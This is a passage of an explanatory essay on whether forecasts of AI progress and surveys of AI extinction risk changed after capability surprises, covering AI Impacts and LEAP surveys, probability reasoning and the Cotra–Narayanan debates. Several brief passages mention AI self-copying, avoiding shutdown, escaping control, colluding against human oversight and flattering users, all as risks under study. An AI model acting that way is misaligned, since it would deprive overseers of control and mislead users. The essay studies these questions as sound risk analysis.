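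The errors also varied with who was forecasting. The AI Digest respondents expected fast progress and came close on several benchmarks, while the LEAP experts' forecasts were too low on a hard coding test. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, its faster scenario predicted more progress than had occurred by August 2026. Citing only one of these groups can make forecasters look systematically too cautious or too aggressive. In the AI Digest survey, the same people made errors in both directions, so their general attitude to AI can't fully explain those errors.

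How long messy work will lag behind is still in dispute. Todd reports in *the most important graph in ai right* that METR rated its own tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. That supports a constant delay, though none of those tasks was as messy as original research. Dwarkesh Patel expects the delay in AI research to end abruptly. He argues, as summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI went from useless to superb within about three years. Naam's figures from June to October suggest otherwise, but five months of data from one company are too little to settle the question.

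Dangerous tasks also differ in how clearly they can be scored. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, often within minutes, so a model can practise it much as it practises mathematics. The AI Digest respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, which tests hacking, more than on any other benchmark. Hacking ability may well therefore arrive earlier than forecasters expect. Making a pathogen takes laboratory work, where a mistake may not show up for days, and a takeover would presumably require AI to run long projects against people trying to stop it. Someone who extrapolates from benchmark scores could expect these abilities too early, as the experts did with the software developers.

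## Surveys: whether risk estimates moved after the surprises

In the year after ChatGPT appeared, AI researchers moved their expected date for human-level AI much closer, but their typical estimate of the danger did not change. The evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has asked researchers who publish at leading machine learning venues almost the same questions four times since 2016. Because the surveys cover both progress and catastrophe, they offer a rough test of whether the field's views on the two change together.

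### Earlier dates and an unchanged median

One question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) concerns high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

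In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. The next survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, ran from June to August 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, and put the date at 2060. The field's overall forecast had therefore hardly changed after GPT-3, even though the model had astonished some of the people who wrote about it. By autumn 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047.

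The surveys also ask respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. It was also 5% in 2016, according to Grace's *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods.

These answers can be consistent, because the second question is close to one about conditional risk. It asks what the machines would do to humanity, regardless of when they arrive. A researcher can expect them 13 years earlier and see no reason to change the 5%. Still, the median answer didn't change in 2023, even though respondents had seen a surprise and heard prominent people argue that it was alarming, including in two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

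Forecasts for narrower milestones shifted by an average of one year, rather than 13, and not all in the same direction. Of the 32 milestones in both surveys, Grace and colleagues found that 21 were now expected earlier and 11 later.

### The risk estimates of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved again, to 2042, and that this time the risk estimates rose too. Researchers gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for the same question as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

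The doubled median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them say 10% or more, and then it jumps. If 51 of 100 respondents say 5% or less and the other 49 say 10% or more, moving two people from 5% to 10% doubles the median but raises the mean by only 0.1 percentage points. The real surveys were near this threshold. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, 51% did, across three versions of the question. All-or-nothing scoring rules made gradual progress in language models look sudden in a similar way.

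Medians can also hide a change. If a tenth of respondents raised their estimates from 25% to 75%, the mean would rise by five points and the median would not move. Estimates at the high end may have risen, since the share of researchers who would feel most optimistic if AI developed "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But 34% preferred a faster pace than the current one, and the same share preferred a slower one.

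Researchers in late 2024 were probably somewhat more worried than those of a year earlier, but the mean estimate rose by only about two points, and some of that could be chance. They also answered before the Olympiad gold medal, the saturation of FrontierMath and METR's findings at Anthropic, so their answers can't show how the wider field reacted to the surprises that changed several prominent forecasters' minds in 2026.

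### Different respondents, different wording

AI Impacts draws a new set of respondents for each survey, so its results can show that the field's forecast dates and risk estimates both moved, but not that the same people changed both. In principle, everyone who brought their date forward in 2024 could have kept their old view of the danger, while other researchers grew more worried for unrelated reasons.

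The pool of respondents has also changed. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences and had 738 respondents, while the 2023 survey covered six venues and had 2,778. Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinions from widening the pool. The 2024 survey kept the six venues, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at such venues. If so, the survey has gradually been reaching a smaller share of the people who see new systems first.

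Self-selection can greatly affect answers like these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a version of the extinction question, and the median answer before the speakers began was about 50%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but most of the tenfold difference from the 2023 survey must come from who chooses to attend an event like this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the opposite worry about surveys of researchers, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it.

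The wording of the questions matters as much. AI Impacts gives half its respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half fixed years and asks for the probabilities. In 2023 the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The gap is wider still between questions about automating every task and questions about automating every occupation, which sound like nearly the same event. The 50% dates in 2023 were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and nobody knows why they differ so much.

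Either effect is larger than the supposed 13-year shift between surveys. Both matter less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost constant and the different versions show change in the same direction. The date for occupations, for example, moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The direction of change is therefore much easier to trust than any particular forecast date.

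### A panel that rated impact

LEAP surveys the same people each time, which avoids the problem of changing respondents. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

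| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, whose XPT forecasts had been further below the eventual results, moved about twice as far as the experts and closed about half the gap between the two groups. These average changes were small, but they combine larger individual changes in both directions. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level.

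The levels measure how much AI changes people's lives, for better or worse, so a higher level doesn't mean a higher risk. Agriculture ranks above electricity because it changed more about how people live, and a future in which AI cured most diseases could share level 10 with one in which it killed everybody. The superforecasters, who had raised their impact rating the most, were also the most optimistic. In the same 2026 survey, about 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with about 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

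A few weeks later, LEAP asked directly about catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 XPT: an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table compares the new medians, taken from Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article, with those from the XPT.

| Catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 |
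|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

AI progress repeatedly exceeded superforecasters' expectations between the two surveys, and their median estimate of the risk this century rose by about a quarter of a percentage point. Their estimate of the risk by 2030 rose tenfold, even though there were four fewer years for the disaster to happen. They seem to think that disaster could come sooner but is not much more likely overall.

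The experts' estimate for the century fell by more than half. Surprise at fast progress would be a strange reason to lower it, so the more likely cause is a change in who counted as an expert. The XPT had few AI experts, and many of its experts had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers. The superforecasters may also be partly different people, so even the small rise in their estimate does not reliably show that individuals changed their minds.

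LEAP's participants do see a link between capability and danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Optimistic and pessimistic participants agreed that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

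These figures also give a rough idea of how much a surprise would change an expert's estimate. If progress could only be slow or rapid, an expert who raised the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points would raise their risk estimate for the century by 0.8 points. This calculation ignores intermediate rates of progress and treats two medians as one person's views. But it suggests that an expert could take a surprise seriously, respond consistently, and still report nearly the same number.

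### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the most accurate forecasters in the XPT were also the most worried, which would be a reason to raise one's own risk estimate. It compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The AI Digest survey had similarly found no reliable link between short timelines and accuracy.

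A result of this kind can rule out only a fairly strong connection. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant by the usual standard. Accuracy on a few dozen questions also depends partly on luck, which weakens the observed correlation. The correlation we should expect to observe is the true correlation with forecasting skill multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If the true correlation were 0.4 and the reliability 10%, the expected correlation would be about 0.13, and in a study of this size it would more often than not fail to reach significance.

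Skill at forecasting AI is even harder to detect. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the results of several of those were closely linked. The rest of the score came from subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The XPT therefore gives no reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried participants based on their record, but it was unlikely to detect any modest relationship between accuracy and worry. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

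### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The most direct attempt to find out what would change people's minds took place in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and 11 who were concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned.

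The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

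Participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many ordinary capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be weak cruxes.

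So disagreement about the next few years of AI progress explained little of the gap. Both groups also put the chance of AI that beats humans in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

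The institute identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The first of these is a question about capability, so a long enough run of surprises could in principle bring the groups closer. But a sceptic who accepted the concerned group's timeline would still have three reasons to doubt the conclusion. The groups also had deeper differences. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous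 behaviour would influence them more.

Informed people can spend weeks on the subject right after a major advance and hardly converge, as these 22 people did. They were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't represent AI researchers or forecasters in general.

### Whether an extinction probability means anything

Some researchers think surveys should not ask for these numbers at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in summer 2024. They object that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction reveals very little about how uncertain or varied respondents' views are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers. About 3% named existential risk, compared with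 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The London survey also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, at 4%, and some of those answers may concern the same danger. The London survey's question would be a poor way to track changes of mind, since someone whose estimate of extinction had risen from 1% to 10% might well still name misinformation.

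Grace defends the AI Impacts surveys mainly against the charge that worried people are more likely to take part. The invitations don't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. Grace also argues that even rough guesses are useful, because they disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried and because governments have to act on somebody's guess.

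That is a good answer to the charge of biased recruitment. But the agreement between people who have thought about the question and people who haven't also suggests that 5% may be what many people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Such an answer could easily stay the same after one or more surprises, because the respondent never worked it out from beliefs about AI progress. The public's answers to a similar question fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the format changed. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable and should prompt more careful analysis.

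In these surveys, people changed their forecast dates more readily than their risk estimates. Some may have kept their risk estimates because they considered whether a mathematics score is evidence about how controllable AI will be and decided that it isn't. Others may have settled on a low estimate years ago and never reconsidered it. Both groups' answers would look the same, but only the first group has a reason for leaving its estimates unchanged.

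## Theory: what a record of surprise does to a probability

People who revise their forecast dates but not their risk estimates may be reasoning well or badly. Probability theory can help tell which, because it limits how a consistent person's estimates can change as evidence arrives.

### Surprises that all fall one way

A forecaster's probability for an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. In discussions of AI it usually goes by the name of an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If *H* is the event and *E* is some evidence that may or may not turn up, then

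*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H*|*E*) × *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H*|not *E*) × *P*(not *E*).

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the rule to check whether people's fears about AI were consistent. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% today, they are leaving out evidence they already expect to see.

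Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. He had put a 5% chance on catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance on anyone developing the kind of AI that could cause it, which implied a risk of about 8% once such systems existed. He expected to be more frightened than that if he actually faced them, so he decided that 5% was too low. This correction assumes that his later judgement would be better. As he points out, someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will panic on board shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today for that reason.

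The rule also limits the chance people can give to a large increase in their own estimate. Someone at 1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, since otherwise the average of their later estimates would be above 1%. A superforecaster at the XPT median of 0.38% can give at most about a 13% chance to ever reaching the AI experts' 3%. If they think the chance is higher, their estimate should already be above 0.38%.

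A consistent person can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, as long as the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by probability, equals their current one. Carlsmith gives an example he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile downstream will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of killing you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero. If your estimate jumped from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign, that would prove your earlier estimate was careless. Someone who thinks AGI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe is in much the same position. They should expect to worry slightly more as it approaches, so growing worry doesn't prove that they were careless before.

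Each year without AGI rules out some early arrival dates, so a forecaster who learns nothing else should slowly move their median later. A series of moves to earlier dates, like Cotra's from 2050 to 2040 and then sooner, therefore means that either there was real news each time or the earlier forecasts were biased. Mowshowitz's charge that forecasters update too late is a claim of bias, and a list of shortened timelines can't establish it without evidence that the news was foreseeable.

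Scored forecasts give a better test. If a forecaster's medians are sound, each result is equally likely to fall above or below them. Six independent results would then all fall on the same side about once in 32 times. Six results that all depend on one improvement in language models count as fewer than six independent results.

Suppose a forecaster does have such a bias, and four benchmark scores come in 8, 9, 11 and 12 points above their forecasts. If the forecaster only widens the distribution, they need a standard deviation of about 10 points to fit these results, and half of their probability still lies below the centre, where no result fell. If they instead move the centre up by 10 points, they need a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, and the observed scores become about six times as likely on average. Four errors are too few to measure a bias exactly, so a careful forecaster would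 keep the standard deviation above 1.6. But the argument from surprise supports only the widening, which is the less useful correction when the errors are one-sided.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces an error of this kind to its source. Cotra's 2020 forecast asked how much computation AGI would need and when developers would be able to afford it. She was close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

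By Epoch AI's figures, the computation available for training was growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms were improving threefold, for a combined growth of nearly elevenfold. If algorithms were improving by only 30% a year, combined growth would be 4.7-fold. If either combined rate could last, a target 30 years away at the slower rate would be about 19 or 20 years away at the faster one. Cotra's theory that more computation would produce more capable AI held up well, so it made sense to correct the rate of algorithmic progress and move the forecast date accordingly. Widening the range around the old date would have left the known error in place.

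A correction can also go too far. A reader's comment on the forum post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who hears several acquaintances say, one after another, that they now believe a claim. If the acquaintances are all relying on the same evidence, a listener who updates a little each time may become more confident than the evidence warrants. The listener should then lower their confidence, and continuing to raise it would make the error worse. The forecasters' reactions to METR's findings in November 2026 could lead to the same error.

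How much correction someone needs also depends on whose forecasts they have been using. Someone who still relied on the superforecasters' 2022 view of AI progress had good reason to shift the centre of their estimate. The AI Digest respondents had much less reason to do so, because their errors at the end of 2025 included both overestimates and underestimates.

### What a wider timeline does to the risk

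Widening a forecast can raise the risk in one period and lower it in another. As an invented example, suppose the wait for dangerous AI, counted from 2026, has a median of 24 years and a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This rules out arrival in the past and leaves a long tail of late dates. With a spread, σ, of 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability falls between 11 and 53 years after 2026. Raising σ to 1.2 widens that range to between 7 and 80 years.

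The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/σ), where *m* is the median wait and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The last two columns of the table use an assumed 10% chance that such an AI causes a catastrophe, whenever it arrives.

| Timeline | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2100 | Risk from AI that arrives by 2030 | Risk from AI that arrives by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
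| Original (median 24 years, σ = 0.8) | 1.3% | 92% | 0.13% | 9.2% |
| Wider (median 24 years, σ = 1.2) | 6.8% | 83% | 0.68% | 8.3% |
| Earlier (median 12 years, σ = 0.8) | 8.5% | 99% | 0.85% | 9.9% |
| Earlier and wider (median 12 years, σ = 1.2) | 18% | 94% | 1.8% | 9.4% |

A forecaster who responds to surprises only by becoming less certain should consider arrival in the next four years about five times as likely as before, and arrival within the century slightly less likely. Widening the forecast around the same median raises the chance of arrival by any date before the median and lowers the chance by any date after it.

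The same increase in uncertainty therefore has opposite effects on people with different medians. For someone whose median is one year away, raising σ from 0.8 to 1.2 lowers the chance of arrival within three years from about 92% to 82%. Forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would become less worried about the next three years if they became less certain but kept the same median.

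Halving the median raises both risks, but it barely changes the risk over the century, because the original forecast already gave AI a 92% chance of arriving by 2100. Even certainty that AI will arrive by then could add less than one percentage point to that risk. This may be why the LEAP superforecasters raised their estimate of catastrophe by 2030 proportionally much more than their estimate for 2100.

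Uncertainty about the conditional risk works differently from uncertainty about dates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest entry, Bates modelled catastrophe as the result of several steps, each with a probability that might be wrong by orders of magnitude. His headline estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%. He found it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%, although the contest's organisers had treated 7% to 35% as the plausible range.

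The answer depends heavily on how a forecaster combines the possibilities. Suppose two equally credible views put the risk at 0.1% and 30%. Their simple average is about 15%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.7%. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader thought the essay had greatly exaggerated the case for geometric averaging. Its author still considered a geometric average of odds a sound default, but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for the simple average. For one person who is unsure which view is right, the simple average is correct, because it follows from the same law of total expectation. Geometric averages are a way of pooling different people's judgements, and using one here can almost erase a serious possibility of high risk.

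### Doubt about one's own model

An estimate of a very small risk depends on the argument behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, and separated the two possibilities:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

If a safety report calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that figure is only *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of disaster given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

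One in a thousand is a low guess for how often scientific papers contain serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and serious flaws often don't lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small, even if the collider is perfectly safe.

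The XPT medians are much less extreme, so the chance of a mistake has to be larger to matter. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% gives a 20% chance that the AI experts have the right view of extinction and an 80% chance that the superforecasters do. Their estimate becomes

0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3% ≈ 0.9%.

An expert who gives the superforecasters' view the same 20% weight goes from 3% to about 2.5%. Both estimates move by about half a percentage point, but the superforecaster's more than doubles while the expert's falls by about a sixth. Together, the adjustments reduce the ratio between the two estimates from nearly eight to less than three. People often present humility as a reason for more concern about AI, and for someone with a very low estimate it usually is. But someone at 70% who gave the superforecasters' view the same weight would drop to about 56%.

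Ord and colleagues acknowledged that doubt can lower a risk estimate, and that it does so when the estimate is extremely high. But doubt raises an extremely low estimate, because almost any alternative is higher.

Another problem, harder to fix, is that the formula corrects the output of a particular argument, but the XPT asked people for their overall opinion. A superforecaster may have reached 0.38% after allowing for the chance that the experts were right, especially after months of debate with them. Applying the formula would then count the same doubt twice. The formula is safest when forecasters can name the argument behind their figure, for instance that progress will be slow, and ask what they would believe without it.

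A capability surprise can also change the 20%. The resolved XPT questions favoured the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 2.8. If that factor applied in full to the experts' view of extinction, the superforecaster's 20% would rise to 41%, and their estimate of the risk would rise to about 1.5%. That is a very generous reading of the record, and the estimate would still be only half the experts' figure. If none of the factor applied, the estimate would stay at 0.9%. Ord and colleagues add that independent arguments reduce the doubt. Many sceptics also have reasons for doubt that don't depend on the pace of progress, so a benchmark result doesn't weaken them.

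### How a surprise could raise the conditional risk

None of these adjustments shows that AI would be more dangerous once it arrived. To support that conclusion, a surprise has to change what someone expects of the developers, governments and institutions that would have to cope with AI.

Surprises raise risk most directly by reducing the time to prepare. In a paper on how societies adapt to advanced AI, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that new technologies often bring new risks, through deliberate misuse or unintended consequences. Suppose a country needs five years to agree on and enforce a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. If it starts when it believes a dangerous capability is eight years away, but the capability arrives in three, the country will be exposed for two years.

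The results change if the conditional risk in the invented timeline is not a constant 10% but 20% if the AI arrives before 2040, while people are still unprepared, and 5% if it arrives later. The original timeline then gives a risk of 8.4% from AI that arrives by 2100. Widening the timeline now raises that risk to 9.0%, because it adds early arrivals, which are more dangerous. Halving the median raises it to 13.6%, whereas with a constant conditional risk it added less than one point. Most of the extra risk therefore depends on whether early arrival is more dangerous. LEAP's median expert seems to think it is, having given a much higher risk if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

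Developers may also release a model before discovering that it has a dangerous ability, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 understated a harmless one. If they have published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), nobody can recall the copies.

Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan debated such a case in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Cotra imagined a trial in which AI talked random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that regular testing would show the ability approaching, and preferred controls on other things an attacker would need, such as the materials. Cotra asked what should happen if the first trial found that AI could already do this. Narayanan said that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and a pause would really keep the ability from attackers. A pause could do that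 only if the best openly available models were well behind the leading ones. He therefore accepted that discovering an ability late could call for a much stronger response than seeing it develop gradually, but he did not accept that a late discovery was likely.

The third route is a safeguard that fails because its designers expected a weaker system. Suppose a company has enough staff to check 100 AI-written changes to its software each day, and expects the AI to write 80. If a new model writes 300, two-thirds go unread, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Narayanan argues that safety shouldn't depend on such forecasts. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build defences that work anyway. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues similarly that keeping dangerous AI out of circulation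 is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Resilience would make forecasting errors less harmful. But the essay says that governments still need to invest heavily in it, and a society that hasn't done so remains exposed to the same surprises.

All three routes depend on who was surprised. A developer that had to change its safety measures after testing a finished model would provide much better evidence than a reader surprised by a published score.

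### Whether foresight about progress extends to harm

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting AI progress does not make someone's estimate of extinction risk trustworthy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. One is the frequency of similar past events, which insurers use. Another is physical theory, which astronomers combine with observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. But no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency, and there is no comparable theory of how people would develop AI and lose control of it.

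That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has called many elections correctly and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. The record doesn't support that prediction, because elections are too different from an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor see extinction by AI as similarly different from the questions on which forecasters have earned their reputations.

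Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring can hardly detect forecasters who exaggerate very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it, and the second does the same except when it is below 1%, when they report 1%. The second will sometimes exaggerate a risk ten-thousandfold, but the two will give the same answers to nearly all ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, so the 38 resolved XPT questions are far too few to detect this kind of exaggeration.

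This is a strong objection to treating the experts' 3% as accurate because they forecast the Olympiad result better. It is a much weaker defence of 0.38%, which has no frequency or theory behind it either. If nobody can justify an estimate to within a factor of ten, a low estimate can't show that the danger is negligible. A sceptic whose low estimate relied on a forecast of slow progress has also lost part of the reason for it, whether or not the people who expected faster progress understand extinction risk.

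Some steps towards a catastrophe also resemble ordinary forecasting questions, because forecasters can learn the answer within a year or two. Examples are whether a model will help novices with laboratory work and whether a developer will find a dangerous ability before release. A good record on such questions would be better evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe than a good record of predicting AI results on mathematics tests, although it would not test forecasts of the last steps to extinction.

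### Whether faster progress also helps defenders

A capability that arrives early may help people who prevent harm as well as people who cause it. In computer security, an attacker can use AI to search a system for weaknesses, but the system's owner can run the same search first and fix what it finds. Narayanan points to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year American competition that ended in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended software within seconds. He would like such contests to be held regularly, because ordinary benchmarks measure an AI's skill but not whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. If he saw evidence that attackers were gaining the advantage as AI improved, he would be persuaded that some level of capability was too dangerous to develop without new protections. When he spoke to Cotra in 2025, he saw no such evidence in any field.

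If Narayanan is right, how much defenders can prepare depends on how fast they work as well as on how many years are left. If progress and work on defences both doubled in speed, defenders would have half the time before the dangerous capability arrived but would get the same amount done.

Cotra replied that this depends on being able to trust the AI that does the defending. If many powerful systems had goals that conflicted with people's, they might work together against human control, and people could not then rely on some AIs to restrain the others. Defence also includes slow work that AI may barely speed up. A security team might patch its software in an afternoon, but hospitals still have to install the patch, and a legislature still has to pass a law. Even Narayanan thought the world was badly prepared for pandemics that AI had no part in, though he wasn't sure how much AI would add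 to the danger. So the objection is strongest for software and weakest where protection requires laboratories, factories or public agreement.

### Whether capability turns into impact

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor take the broader position that people and organisations will mostly remain in control of AI as it spreads through the economy. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities. In slides on the same work, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into useful products and the spread of those products through society. A capability surprise belongs to the first stage, and an impressive model can still be far from a useful product.

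The commentator Richard Hanania similarly thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but he asks where the growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life are. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most people failed to foresee some of the harms chatbots caused, such as those from models that flatter their users, while other risks that many had called imminent did not arrive. People have both overestimated and underestimated harm, as they have capability, so knowing that AI was better at mathematics than expected is not enough to correct a forecast of harm.

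Slow adoption protects people only from harms that require wide adoption. Cotra told Narayanan that he was asking when AI would have spread everywhere, which depends on the most cautious users, while she was asking where the first explosive consequence would appear. Criminals don't wait for regulatory approval, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research before selling it to anyone. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start doesn't show that the later effects will resemble those of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor now stress that their case for slow effects on jobs is separate from their case for resilience against misuse, so accepting the first doesn't require accepting the second.

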